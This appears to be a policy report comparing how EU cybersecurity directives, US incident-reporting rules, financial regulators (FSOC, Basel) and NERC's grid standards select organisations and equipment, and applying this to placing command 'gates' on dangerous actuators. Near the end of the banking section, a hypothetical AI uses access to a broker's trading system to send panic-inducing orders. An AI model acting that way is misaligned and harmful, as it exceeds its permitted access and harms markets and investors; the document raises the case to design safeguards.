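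States disagreed about which services were essential. Estonia had a single heading for electricity supply, while Bulgaria had six electricity headings, including one for running electricity markets. Portugal listed electricity distribution and transmission but not production, so a power station that could qualify in Denmark could not qualify in Portugal under the same sector.

Thresholds also differed by country. A company that ran DNS servers for other people's domains had to manage 250,000 domains to qualify as essential in Germany, 100,000 in Poland and just over 1,000 in Slovakia. Some states used market share or the number of customers instead, one used a formula with seven factors, and France had no official thresholds.

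In most states, officials chose the operators, often relying on questionnaires that the operators filled in. In others, operators had to identify themselves and could be fined if they didn't. The European Commission thought the two methods should produce similar lists if the rules were clear. Some authorities preferred one central body to choose, because operators were reluctant to give their own sector's regulator information that it might use against them in other matters. But sector regulators usually understood the industry better.

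A company working in several countries could therefore be on one country's list but not on its neighbour's. The directive required states to consult each other about such companies, but very few did, partly because some regarded the names on their lists as classified. States did not have to give the names to the Commission either, so it could not check whether they treated similar companies alike.

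National discretion did help expose gaps in the 2016 directive's common list. Eleven states used it to add services that the directive had left out, such as data centres, waste water, food, chemicals and post. All of these later appeared in the annexes to NIS2.

In NIS2, the European Parliament and Council blamed member states' discretion over which organisations to cover for extra costs to companies operating across borders and for leaving some states more vulnerable to attack. They chose a uniform size rule to remove the differences between states and give companies legal certainty. NIS2 also rests on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, so treating competitors alike was an aim in itself. Because the size rule was meant to fix inconsistency, its adoption is not evidence that larger organisations are more dangerous.

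The Commission's 2019 report warned about small operators. A clinic or an emergency medical service may have few users, yet patients could die if a cyberattack disabled it. Some supply chains also depend on one small company. At least one state was considering criteria based on the importance of the service rather than size, and the four tests in NIS2 deal with the same problem.

NIS2 gave member states until April 2025 to list the organisations it covers, and they must review the list at least every two years. Organisations have to supply their names, contact details, internet address ranges, sectors, and the countries where they operate, and states can set up systems for them to register themselves. An official could not use this information to identify which companies control equipment such as chlorine valves.

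### The Critical Entities Resilience Directive

The EU kept case-by-case selection for physical threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU 2022/2557), adopted on the same day as NIS2, requires each state to assess its risks and then identify the organisations whose disruption would significantly affect essential services. States consider how many people use the service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long-lasting the effects of a disruption could be, how large an area could be affected, the organisation's market share, and whether alternatives exist. There is no minimum number of staff. States had until 17 July 2026 to identify their first critical entities. They must then tell the Commission how many they have identified in each sector and what thresholds they used.

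A company with 12 staff that runs the only water supply on an island would be too small for the general rule in NIS2, but a government could identify it as critical because the islanders have no alternative. It would then become essential under NIS2, which automatically includes every critical entity.

This flexibility brings back the kind of judgement that produced such different lists under the 2016 directive. It also would not help much with the DNA firm, because the criteria again concern disruption.

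### The Commission's 2026 amendments

In January 2026, the European Commission proposed changes to NIS2, mostly to reduce its burden on companies. Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would create a category of "small mid-caps" between medium-sized and large enterprises. According to Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden*, these are companies with fewer than 750 staff and either revenue of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Small mid-caps in Annex I sectors would normally be classed as important rather than essential, which would lower costs for about 22,500 companies. An electricity company with 400 staff and revenue of €100 million would move from essential to important, while the invented one with 4,000 staff would stay essential.

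Small DNS providers would lose their special treatment and fall outside the directive. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* reports a Commission estimate that the NIS2 changes would relieve 28,700 companies of compliance burdens, including 6,200 micro and small ones. The proposal would also add providers of the EU's digital identity wallets, which would be essential entities whatever their size. A&O Shearman's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* says the scope would also extend to operators of submarine infrastructure and to infrastructure with both civilian and military uses.

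EU law defines an electricity producer as anyone who generates electricity, so a medium-sized bakery with solar panels on its roof could fall under Annex I alongside nuclear power stations. In the change most relevant to gates, the Commission proposes to exclude producers with a total capacity of 1 megawatt or less. It wants to keep those where a cyberattack could cause the "loss, non-controllability or external control" of enough capacity to matter to the grid, and external control is a form of misuse harm.

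The 1-megawatt threshold applies to a company's total generating capacity, so a company cannot avoid it by having many small sites. But many separate companies just below the threshold would not be covered, even if they all used the same flawed control software. A producer above 1 megawatt would still have to meet the size rule to be covered. The Commission cannot make these changes alone, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both adopt them.

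### The American reporting rule

The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) also combines sectors with a size test. Covered organisations must report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. Congress left CISA to define which organisations the law covers, and CISA proposed a rule in April 2024. Under that proposal, an organisation in one of the sixteen critical sectors would be covered if it is not a small business or if it meets a criterion specific to its sector (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*).

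The test for a small business depends on the industry (National Law Review, *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026). The US Small Business Administration sets a limit for each industry code, using staff numbers for some industries and annual receipts for others. Many American manufacturers with several hundred staff count as small, whereas NIS2 would treat a company with 250 staff as large.

The sector criteria bring in smaller organisations because of what they operate. In the 2024 proposal, they included water systems that serve more than 3,300 people and hospitals with at least 100 beds. These thresholds measure the size of the service rather than the number of staff, so a waterworks with ten staff could qualify.

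If the three invented organisations were American, the rule would cover the electricity company because it is not a small business. The cloud provider might well count as small, in which case the rule would cover it only if it met a criterion for its sector, such as supplying the federal government. The DNA firm would also be small. Even a DNA manufacturer with 300 staff could count as small under the American limits, so the rule might not cover it, though it does cover a ten-person waterworks.

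CISA estimated that its proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). That is about 225 times the number of assets on CISA's priority list in 2021. The proposal relies on organisations to identify themselves, so CISA does not have to choose them individually. Lawyers are already advising companies to check whether they are covered. This approach takes the government little work, but an organisation that gets the answer wrong may go unnoticed until something goes wrong there.

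The proposed duty to report also covers every system in the organisation. Fein and colleagues note that an incident could be reportable even if it affected computers that nobody considers critical infrastructure. At public meetings that CISA held in June 2026, several participants said this would flood the agency with reports of little value.

Many participants also wanted CISA to drop the size test and rely on the sector criteria. *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* reports that CISA had invited comments on whether to change or eliminate the test. At the meetings, officials asked for specific wording and objective criteria but made no commitments.

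CISA missed its September 2026 target for the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October. The rule was still under review and unpublished on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The draft is not public, and Mondaq's *Last Call For Public Comment On DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it is unclear how far CISA has changed the proposal. The size test and the estimate of 316,000 organisations come from the 2024 proposal, and either could change.

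### How well size predicts harm

A size rule is easy to apply because staff numbers and turnover already appear in a company's accounts. Companies can predict whether the rule will cover them before they expand into a new country, and it should treat similar companies in Lisbon and Helsinki the same way. Size is also a rough indicator of how much harm a failure would cause, since an electricity distributor with 4,000 staff probably supplies more homes than one with 40. Large companies can also more easily afford a compliance department.

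Size is a much weaker guide to misuse harm, which depends on what a company's equipment can be commanded to do. Suppose a company with 12 staff maintains the control systems of 300 pumping stations over the internet. Annex I of NIS2 includes companies that manage other companies' IT systems, but this one is too small to be covered unless its government makes an exception. One stolen password could give an intruder control of all 300 stations. Automation makes such cases more likely because it lets fewer people run more equipment. Conversely, a courier company with 5,000 staff is classed as an "important" entity under NIS2, even though its sorting machines could do little damage outside the depot.

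Including the wrong company is tolerable when the duties are to report incidents and keep computers secure. Most companies should secure their computers anyway, and reporting costs little in a year without incidents. Gating actuators would cost more. If each of the 316,000 organisations in CISA's estimate had only ten actuators to gate, more than three million would need gates. Many of those would control harmless equipment, while a synthesiser in a 15-person firm would still have no gate.

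NIS2's treatment of DNS providers is the better precedent. The directive covers them because of what they do, regardless of size. A similar rule for companies that synthesise DNA would cover the 15-person firm without anyone having to estimate the effects of its closure. It would be almost as easy to apply as the size rule, since a company knows whether it makes DNA. However, legislators would have to recognise that an activity is dangerous before they could list it, and later resist pressure to exempt small firms. The Commission has proposed releasing small DNS providers from NIS2 as part of a drive to cut administrative costs for small and medium-sized companies by 35 per cent.

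## How financial regulators identify systemically important institutions

Financial regulators also consider a firm's size, along with how closely it is tied to other firms and how hard it would be to replace. They call a firm a systemically important financial institution, or SIFI, if they judge that its failure could endanger the financial system. The current rules date from after the 2007–09 crisis, in which trouble at large, heavily indebted firms spread to others. Some of those firms were not banks and had not been closely supervised. American regulators now vote on whether to designate individual non-bank firms, while an international committee scores the largest banks with a formula.

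### How the United States designates non-bank firms

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC). The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and the other voting members include the heads of the Federal Reserve and the main market and banking regulators. FSOC can place a non-bank financial company under the supervision of the Federal Reserve, which then sets standards for it on matters such as capital. This designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair, according to a proposal for new guidance (Financial Stability Oversight Council, 2026). That is seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled.

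The Dodd-Frank Act lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designate a non-bank financial company as systemically important on either of two grounds. Under the distress standard, FSOC must find that material financial distress at the company could threaten the country's financial stability. Under the activities standard, it must find that the "nature, scope, size, scale, concentration, interconnectedness, or mix" of the company's activities could threaten that stability. A profitable company in no danger of failing could meet the activities standard, so American law allows regulators to designate a firm for harm it might do while working normally. In practice, FSOC has relied on the distress standard for every non-bank it has designated.

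FSOC must consider ten factors and may add others. Four concern the company's finances: its leverage (how much it has borrowed relative to its own capital), its assets, its liabilities and reliance on short-term funding, and commitments that don't appear on its balance sheet. Three concern its place in the economy: its dealings with other major financial companies, its importance as a source of credit, and its lending to poorer communities. FSOC also considers the mix of the company's activities, whether it owns the assets it handles or manages them for clients, and how closely other agencies already regulate it. The Act doesn't assign weights to these factors or set a threshold for designation.

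Under the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023), staff first review a company using mostly public and regulatory information. They must notify the company at least 60 days before the council votes on whether to begin an in-depth review, and the company can submit evidence and meet the staff before the vote. Owners of sites in the National Asset Database could expect far less opportunity to respond, but a designated company also faces much heavier duties.

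### The 2012 thresholds and the first four firms

FSOC used to start with a numerical screen, which it published in April 2012. A company went forward for closer review if it had at least $50 billion in total assets and met at least one of these thresholds:

- $30 billion of outstanding credit default swaps on the company, which are contracts that pay out if it defaults
- $3.5 billion of liabilities from derivatives
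- $20 billion of debt
- total assets at least 15 times its equity
- debt due within a year equal to at least 10 per cent of its total assets.

A hypothetical finance company has $60 billion in assets, $5 billion in equity, few derivatives and $18 billion in debt, of which $7 billion falls due within a year. Its assets are only 12 times its equity and its total debt is below the threshold, but its short-term debt equals 11.7 per cent of its assets, which is high enough to send it to the next stage of review. If it replaced $1.5 billion of that short-term debt with longer-term loans, the ratio would fall to 9.2 per cent and the screen would no longer select it. The change would also make the company somewhat safer, because fewer lenders could demand repayment at short notice.

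The screen was only a first step, and FSOC could also review companies below the thresholds. FSOC later dropped the thresholds, and staff committees now identify companies for review by monitoring markets. The four companies that FSOC designated under the 2012 guidance were all very large, but it designated them because of how their distress would spread.

| Company | Designated | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
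| AIG, an insurer | July 2013 | Many firms had financial exposure to it. Customers could cash in life insurance and annuities early, forcing it to sell assets quickly. |
| General Electric Capital Corporation, a lender | July 2013 | It depended on short-term borrowing from investors such as money market funds, and was an important source of credit to businesses and consumers. |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | Customers could withdraw money from many of its policies with little or no penalty. Other financial firms were exposed to it through derivatives and lending. |
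| MetLife, an insurer | December 2014 | It raised money from institutional investors and lent out securities, so a loss of confidence could force it to sell assets quickly. |

For each of the four nonbank financial companies it designated, the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) described how the company's distress could spread to the wider economy. If customers or lenders asked for their money, the company would sell bonds to pay them. The sales would push down bond prices, causing losses at other firms that owned similar bonds. None of the four is designated today. FSOC removed three of the designations, and a court struck down the fourth after MetLife sued.

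A regulator choosing which equipment should require safety proofs could borrow the practice of writing out each step that could lead to harm. At a chemical plant, a forged command might open a valve and release a cloud of gas over a town. Engineers could then challenge a particular step, for example by showing that a mechanical stop prevents the valve from opening far enough to release that much gas.

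### How the Basel Committee scores global banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and supervisors, identifies global systemically important banks mostly by calculating a score. Its *Global systemically important banks* sets out five categories, each worth 20 per cent of the score.

| Category | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Size | The bank's total exposures, a broad measure of its assets and commitments |
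| Cross-border activity | Claims on, and liabilities to, parties outside the bank's home country |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on other financial firms, liabilities to them, and securities the bank has issued |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held in custody for clients, underwriting of new shares and bonds, and trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, securities held for trading or sale, and "Level 3" assets, which have no readily observable market value |

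For each of the thirteen indicators, the Committee calculates the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent). The sample's exposures came to €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, so a bank with €1.68 trillion would score 150 for size. The Committee averages the indicators within each category, giving payments and custody twice the weight of underwriting and trading volume. It then averages the five categories and rounds to the nearest whole number. A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list.

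The Basel Committee set this cut-off using data from the end of 2012 and still uses it. A new version of its rules, *SCO40 Global systemically important banks* (2023), makes technical amendments and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

#### A worked example

Suppose a bank scores 150 for size, 200 for cross-border activity, 100 for interconnectedness, 80 for substitutability and 170 for complexity. The average is

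(150 + 200 + 100 + 80 + 170) ÷ 5 = 700 ÷ 5 = 140,

so the bank is on the list. If it cuts its complexity score to 115, the total falls to 645 and the average to 129, which takes it off.

The easiest way for the bank to lose those 55 points of complexity may be to sell Level 3 assets, which totalled only €756 billion across the whole sample at the end of 2024. Suppose the bank held €18.9 billion of them, which is 250 basis points, and scored 130 on each of the other two complexity indicators. Selling about €12.5 billion would lower its Level 3 score to 85 and its complexity score to 115. To get the same reduction in its overall score through the size category, it would have to cut its total exposures by about €618 billion. (Both figures ignore the small effect on the sample's totals.) So although the categories have equal weights, a euro of Level 3 assets affects the overall score far more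 than a euro of total exposures. Banks also have a reason to make such adjustments just before the reporting date, which is why the Basel Committee has consulted on using yearly averages, as the research firm Finadium reported.

#### Scores relative to other banks

A bank's score is its share of a total, so it depends on what other banks do. If every bank in the sample doubled its derivatives, no score would change, although a failure might do more damage. If the sample were 75 identical banks, each would score 133 and all would be on the list, but adding five more would lower every score to 125 and empty the list. The real sample is far from uniform, so the list is reasonably stable, but a relative score would be a poor way to decide which DNA synthesisers need gates. If every machine became able to make longer and more dangerous sequences, their shares would stay the same. A fixed threshold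 based on what a machine can make would avoid this problem.

Supervisors can depart from the formula, but the Committee expects them to do so only in rare cases and with documented evidence. To guard against favouritism, a bank's home supervisor needs a stronger justification to propose a requirement below the formula's result than one above it. Other countries' supervisors, who may want to burden a foreign competitor, face the stricter test when they propose a higher requirement. A government deciding on gates could treat requests from an industry's own regulator with similar caution.

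#### The 2026 list

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among the major economies, publishes the list each November, most recently on 25 November 2026. The table combines the Basel Committee's score ranges with the names in Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026), a Hungarian report on the new list. The surcharge is extra capital from shareholders, measured as a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets.

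| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

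The same 29 banks were on the 2025 list. Gandel (2026) reports in *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* that BNP Paribas moved up a bucket and MUFG moved down one, and that the Federal Reserve sets the surcharges for American banks. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets would need €5 billion of extra capital in bucket 1 and €10 billion in bucket 3. Regulators try to keep bucket 5 empty so that its higher surcharge discourages the largest bank from growing further.

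According to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), listed banks must also be able to absorb further losses in a crisis, plan for an orderly failure, and meet higher expectations for risk management. These measures make failure less likely or less damaging, but none is designed to stop a healthy bank from carrying out a fraudulent instruction.

### Payment systems and clearing houses

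The bank formula gives little weight to whether a bank provides a service that everyone else uses. A bank that processed every payment in the sample and did nothing else the formula counts would score 10,000 for payments and, because payments make up a third of the substitutability category, 3,333 for that category. But the Committee caps the category score at 500 and counts it as a fifth of the overall score, so the bank would score only 100 overall. That is too low to put it on the list, and supervisors would have to add it by judgement. The Committee introduced the cap after finding in 2013 that the category affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody more than it had intended.

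Under a separate provision of the US Dodd-Frank Act, FSOC can designate "financial market utilities", which run systems for transferring, clearing or settling payments and trades among financial firms. FSOC considers the value of the transactions a utility processes, its exposure to the firms it deals with, its links to other utilities, and how its failure or disruption would affect markets. In July 2012, FSOC designated eight utilities, including the operator of CHIPS, a system for large dollar payments; CLS Bank, which settles currency trades; and the Options Clearing Corporation.

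A clearing house is an example of a channel that can matter more than its users. When one firm sells a contract to another, the clearing house becomes the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. Neither firm has to worry whether the other can pay, but both depend on the clearing house, which collects collateral from them in case they default. If 50 firms all traded directly with one another, there would be 1,225 pairs to watch. With a clearing house, there are 50 links, and its operator sees both sides of every trade it clears. FSOC can designate the clearing house without designating the 50 firms.

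This part of financial designation is the most useful for placing gates. A gate in front of a payment system could check commands from thousands of computers, including those of small firms that would never be designated themselves. The gate's rule could be fairly simple, such as a limit on how much a member can pay out in an hour without further approval. Designated utilities already have to give regulators advance notice of changes that could materially affect their risks, so a regulator could examine changes to the gate or its rule beforehand.

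Such a gate would still have serious limitations. If a thief with a member's valid credentials sent payments of €50 million each and the hourly limit were €2 billion, the first forty would go through. The gate would cap the loss, but it could not prove that the member intended the payments. It could also do harm by blocking legitimate payments, because banks often rely on incoming payments to make their own. A faulty rule at one small bank would inconvenience its customers, but the same fault at the central payment system could leave the whole market short of cash.

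### Whether to designate firms or activities

Designating individual firms is an entity-based approach, in which regulators pick a company and the extra supervision covers the whole company. Under an activity-based approach, they write a rule for anyone who does a certain thing, such as borrowing for a few days to buy bonds that take months to sell. The two approaches can overlap. FSOC designates particular clearing houses, for example, because of the service they provide. The Act also lets it designate payment, clearing and settlement activities themselves.

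Activity-based rules work better when many firms create a risk together. Suppose thirty funds each borrow money to buy $10 billion of the same type of bond. The failure of any one might be harmless, so a firm-by-firm review would designate none of them. But if lenders withdraw from all thirty at once, the funds may have to sell $300 billion of bonds into a falling market. A limit on that kind of borrowing would cover every fund, including new entrants from their first day. Investors therefore could not escape it by moving their money to a smaller fund.

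Designating firms works better than regulating activities when the danger comes from a combination of activities. An insurer might sell policies that customers can cash in, lend out its securities and trade derivatives. Each business might look manageable to its own regulator, but in a panic the insurer could need cash for all three on the same day. A supervisor responsible for the whole company is more likely to notice this risk than three agencies that each regulate one activity.

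FSOC has changed its position on whether to address risky activities before designating companies. In 2023, it gave designation the same priority as its other powers, arguing that waiting for existing regulators to address an activity could delay action until it was too late. This is a strong objection to starting with activities in the United States, because FSOC can often only make recommendations to those regulators, who may ignore them. The 2026 proposal would return to starting with activities, in keeping with FSOC's aim of finding risks across the whole system. FSOC would designate a company only if an activity-based approach could not, or did not, adequately address the risk. It would sometimes ask an existing regulator for a written response by a set date, which would partly answer the objection about delay. According to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026), FSOC was still working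 on the final version in July.

The two positions also differ over whether designation must pass a cost-benefit test. Suppose designating a company costs $100 million a year and its failure would cost the economy $200 billion. Designation is worthwhile if it reduces the annual chance of failure by 0.1 percentage points, for an expected benefit of $200 million a year, but not if it reduces the chance by only 0.02 points, for a benefit of $40 million. The decision therefore depends on a very small change in probability that nobody can measure well, and in 2023 FSOC considered such estimates too unreliable to be useful. The 2026 proposal would require them anyway, on the view that FSOC should not impose costs unless the expected benefits justify them.

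FSOC also argued in 2023 that assessing how likely a company was to get into trouble could cause a run on it, since creditors might withdraw their money if they learned of the assessment. The Basel Committee avoids this problem by scoring only the impact of a bank's failure, not its likelihood. Similarly, a public ranking of the plants most vulnerable to attack would help attackers, so a rule for gates could focus on how much harm a command could do. Regulators would still need to establish that the equipment accepts digital commands, but engineers can check that without predicting who might attack.

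Activity-based designation suits most equipment better, because a dangerous DNA sequence is equally dangerous whichever company makes it. The main exception is an organisation whose separate systems become dangerous in combination. For example, a plant might have one controller for a furnace and another for its cooling, and a command from each could be safe alone but cause an explosion together. Whoever writes the safety rule to prevent this has to consider the whole plant.

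### What carries over to equipment

The Basel Committee gives a higher score to a bank whose services customers could not easily replace. Substitutability is also useful for placing gates, but there it concerns how easily an attacker could replace the machine. If only one plant in the country can produce a certain toxin, a single gate there could block that route to the toxin. For machines that many laboratories own, such as DNA synthesisers, the requirement would have to cover every machine of that type.

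Interconnection carries over more directly, although the measure should change from money owed between firms to the number of actuators a single login or software update can reach. By this measure, the 12-person company that maintains 300 pumping stations would rank far above a much larger company whose machines each need a separate operator on site.

The Committee's openness about its data would also help. It publishes the cut-off, the sample totals and the banks' indicators, so a bank can work out its own score and see what would change it. American states have never been able to make a similar check against the priority list, because its minimums are secret. Publishing all the data would be risky for equipment, because details of the most dangerous valves would help an attacker choose a target. A regulator could publish the formula and the cut-off but keep each operator's figures confidential,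 and operators could still check their own results.

A published score also gives operators a reason to reduce it, so it needs to use indicators that operators can lower only by making their systems safer. If remote access raised a plant's score, its owner might disconnect a valve from the network and have a person turn it by hand, which would make the valve harder to attack. But if the score depended on staff numbers, the owner could lower it by outsourcing staff without making the valve any safer.

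Averaging scores across categories is less suitable for deciding which machines need safety proofs than for ranking banks. A bank with moderate scores in every category may well be more important than one with a single high score. But a DNA synthesiser might score 600 for the harm its products could do and zero for size, connections and everything else. Its average over five categories would be 120, below the cut-off for banks. A rule for requiring safety proofs would do better to include any machine that exceeds a limit on a single serious kind of harm.

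The main limitation of the bank score is that it measures only the harm a firm's failure would cause, and a firm can carry out a hostile instruction without failing. For example, a small broker could have a score close to zero and a direct connection to a stock exchange. An AI with access to the broker's trading system could send thousands of orders designed to start a panic. The exchange would execute them like any others, and the broker might even make money. A regulator would have found no reason in the broker's balance sheet to put a gate there, although a gate at the exchange could have limited how many orders the broker sent.

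## How grid and chemical rules select equipment by physical thresholds

Electricity regulators in North America rate individual control systems, so their list comes closer to naming actuators than a list of companies or banks does. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States and can enforce them. CIP-002, one of NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards, sorts control systems by importance. A US programme for chemical plants, which ran from 2007 until Congress let it lapse in 2023, also used physical thresholds and treated a chemical that someone might steal differently from one that might escape.

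### What CIP-002 lists

CIP-002 applies to the bulk electric system, broadly the power stations and high-voltage lines that supply whole regions, but not the local wires that lead to homes. It lists equipment by cyber system, meaning one or more programmable devices that do a job together, such as controlling a turbine. A gate would have to check the commands these devices send to breakers and valves.

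According to NERC's *Low Impact Criteria Review Report* (2022), a device counts under the grid rules only if it would adversely affect grid equipment within 15 minutes "if rendered unavailable, degraded, or misused". A controller that can shut down a turbine meets this test, but a computer that orders coal does not if the plant keeps several days' supply on site. Utilities also cannot exclude a device because a spare line or generator would take over.

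The word "misused" makes this test broader than the American statutory definition of critical infrastructure, which mentions only incapacity and destruction. The stated purpose of the newest approved version, NERC's *CIP-002-8*, is likewise to protect systems in proportion to the harm that their "loss, compromise, or misuse" could do to the grid. According to FERC's *North American Electric Reliability Corporation; Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026), CIP-002-8 cannot take effect before its predecessor, CIP-002-7. FERC approved both on the same day in March 2026, with CIP-002-7 approved as part of its *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026).

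Each cyber system gets one of three ratings. These are the main criteria:

| Rating | Cyber systems that qualify |
|---|---|
| High | Those at control centres that coordinate the grid across a wide region, balance supply and demand for at least 3,000 megawatts (MW) of generation, or run certain large plants and substations |
| Medium | Those associated with plants of at least 1,500 MW, transmission equipment at 500 kilovolts (kV) or more, well-connected substations between 200 and 499 kV, or schemes that automatically cut off at least 300 MW of demand in an emergency |
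| Low | All others in the bulk electric system |

NERC measures how well connected a substation is by assigning 1,300 points to each line of 300 to 499 kV and 700 to each line of 200 to 299 kV. The substation's cyber systems rate medium if it has more than 3,000 points and connects to at least three other substations. A substation with two 345 kV lines and one 230 kV line, each going to a different substation, would meet both conditions with 3,300 points. One with four 230 kV lines would have only 2,800, so its cyber systems would rate low unless another criterion applied.

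A utility can work out which of its equipment is covered from a map of its own network. CIP-002 uses voltage and megawatts as substitutes for harm, so it doesn't require the estimates of deaths and losses that were needed for the national priority list. Grid planners can still use their judgement to include a smaller plant if they find that the network needs it to avoid a serious reliability problem.

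Utilities have to identify each high- and medium-impact system, but for low-impact systems they only have to name the sites that contain them. Most systems are low impact, so most of the grid equipment that accepts commands is never listed individually.

### Four generators at one plant

A power station might have four units of 500 MW each, all run by one control system. An intruder who took over that system could shut down all 2,000 MW within minutes. This exceeds the 1,500 MW criterion, so the system rates medium. If the owner gives each unit its own control system, the plant still generates 2,000 MW, but no single system can stop more than 500 MW, so all four rate low.

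| Arrangement | Most that one system can affect | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| One system for all four units | 2,000 MW | Medium |
| One system for three units, another for the fourth | 1,500 MW | Medium for the first, low for the other |
| Two systems with two units each | 1,000 MW | Low |
| Four separate systems | 500 MW | Low |

The table assumes that no other criterion applies. It also depends on the meaning of "shared", because the 1,500 MW criterion covers only systems that the units share. In 2016, NERC asked FERC to approve an interpretation under which "shared" refers to a discrete system that serves several units, so four identical controllers do not count as one shared system. CIP-002-8 now includes "discrete" in the criterion itself.

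The owner also has to examine everything else the units share. A controller that regulates the gas supply to all four can stop the whole plant almost immediately, so it rates medium even after the owner splits the turbine controls. If the units burn coal and each has an eight-hour supply in its own bunker, a failure of the shared conveyor would not affect them within the test's 15 minutes.

Splitting one system that controls 2,000 MW of generation into four separate systems that control 500 MW each can be an improvement. Grid operators keep enough reserve to cope with the sudden loss of a large generator, and 500 MW is much easier to replace than 2,000 MW. An intruder would have to break into all four systems to disrupt the full 2,000 MW.

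But separation also takes the plant out of the stricter rules, since low-impact systems have fewer security requirements. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker had a 1 per cent chance each year of taking over the old shared system and has a 2 per cent chance with each of the four less protected new ones. If the four chances are independent, the risk of losing all four systems in a year is 0.02⁴, or about one in six million. Now suppose the new systems use the same password, so that an attacker who gets into one has an even chance of getting into all the others. The chance of getting into at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 per cent, so the risk of losing all four is about 3.9 per cent, nearly four times the risk before the separation. CIP-002 rates the four systems low in both cases, because its criterion is based on how many megawatts each system controls and doesn't consider passwords.

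### When utilities chose their own critical assets

Under the first three versions of CIP-002, which contained no megawatt criteria, each utility devised its own method of assessing risk. It used that method to identify "critical assets", such as power stations and substations, and then the critical computers that supported them. All the security requirements in the series applied to those computers and to no others.

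NERC surveyed companies on whether they had identified critical assets, covering the second half of 2008. Assante (2009), NERC's chief security officer, reported the results in an April letter to the industry, *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*. Only 31 per cent of companies had identified at least one critical asset, and 23 per cent had identified a critical computer. The share with a critical asset was 29 per cent among owners and operators of power stations and just under 63 per cent among owners of transmission lines.

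Assante accepted that most of the small companies owned nothing that deserved the highest priority, and he regarded the low overall figures as partly a sign that the standard was working. He was more worried about the figures for power stations and transmission. NERC planned to check whether 73 per cent of the companies in two of its compliance groups really owned nothing that would affect the reliability of the grid.

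Assante's explanation was that engineers were applying a sound principle to the wrong problem. They design the grid to keep running after the worst single failure, and sometimes after several, so they can easily conclude that no one substation is critical. But an attacker could manipulate every protective device in a substation at once, or do so in several substations. Assante wrote that he chose the word "manipulate" deliberately, because companies needed to consider misuse as well as loss. The official definition of a critical asset at the time mentioned only assets being "destroyed, degraded, or otherwise rendered unavailable".

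He also thought many companies had started by assuming that nothing was critical and then added items. He suggested starting with everything on the list and removing an asset only after showing that it did not belong there. Under the same approach to gates, an owner who wanted to leave a machine ungated would have to show that it did not need a gate, but this would create a lot of work for owners of harmless equipment.

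The letter does not accuse anyone of bad faith, and the survey could not show how many assets companies had wrongly left out. Still, a company that called an asset critical took on costs that a less candid company avoided. That December, NERC (2009) reduced this disadvantage somewhat by promising in a bulletin to count compliance deadlines for newly identified assets from 1 April 2010. It also told companies not to wait for the next version of the standard before reviewing their lists.

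The fourth version, which NERC's board approved in January 2011, introduced fixed criteria. NERC (2011) called them "bright-line criteria" in a filing to FERC. FERC approved the fifth version in November 2013, before the fourth had taken effect, and the fifth replaced it. The fifth version introduced the high, medium and low ratings and gave every cyber system in the bulk electric system at least some protection. NERC says the number of devices within the standards' scope grew from a relatively small set to "literally millions".

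Utilities still apply the criteria to their own equipment, but an auditor can check a line's voltage much more easily than a company's judgment of what is critical. Enforcement remains crude in one respect, because NERC grades a mistake mainly by how many systems the utility missed. If a utility has 100 or fewer high- and medium-impact systems, failing to identify up to five of them is the mildest grade of violation, regardless of which ones it missed.

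### Many small sites at once

Thresholds applied to each site separately are a poor defence against an attacker who can reach many sites. In December 2020, the security firm FireEye disclosed that attackers had compromised SolarWinds' Orion, a widely used network-management product. Two months later, NERC's board withdrew a planned change to CIP-002 that would have let some control centres be rated low-impact, and ordered a broader review of low-impact systems.

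The review team's 2022 report found that the great majority of low-impact generating sites had less than 500 MW of capacity, and that most low-impact substations had at most one line above 300 kV or two above 200 kV. Losing any one of these sites would generally be a local event, but an attacker who controlled many of them could cause problems across an entire interconnection, one of the few large networks that make up the continent's grid. The team still recommended keeping the criteria unchanged and strengthening protection for all low-impact systems.

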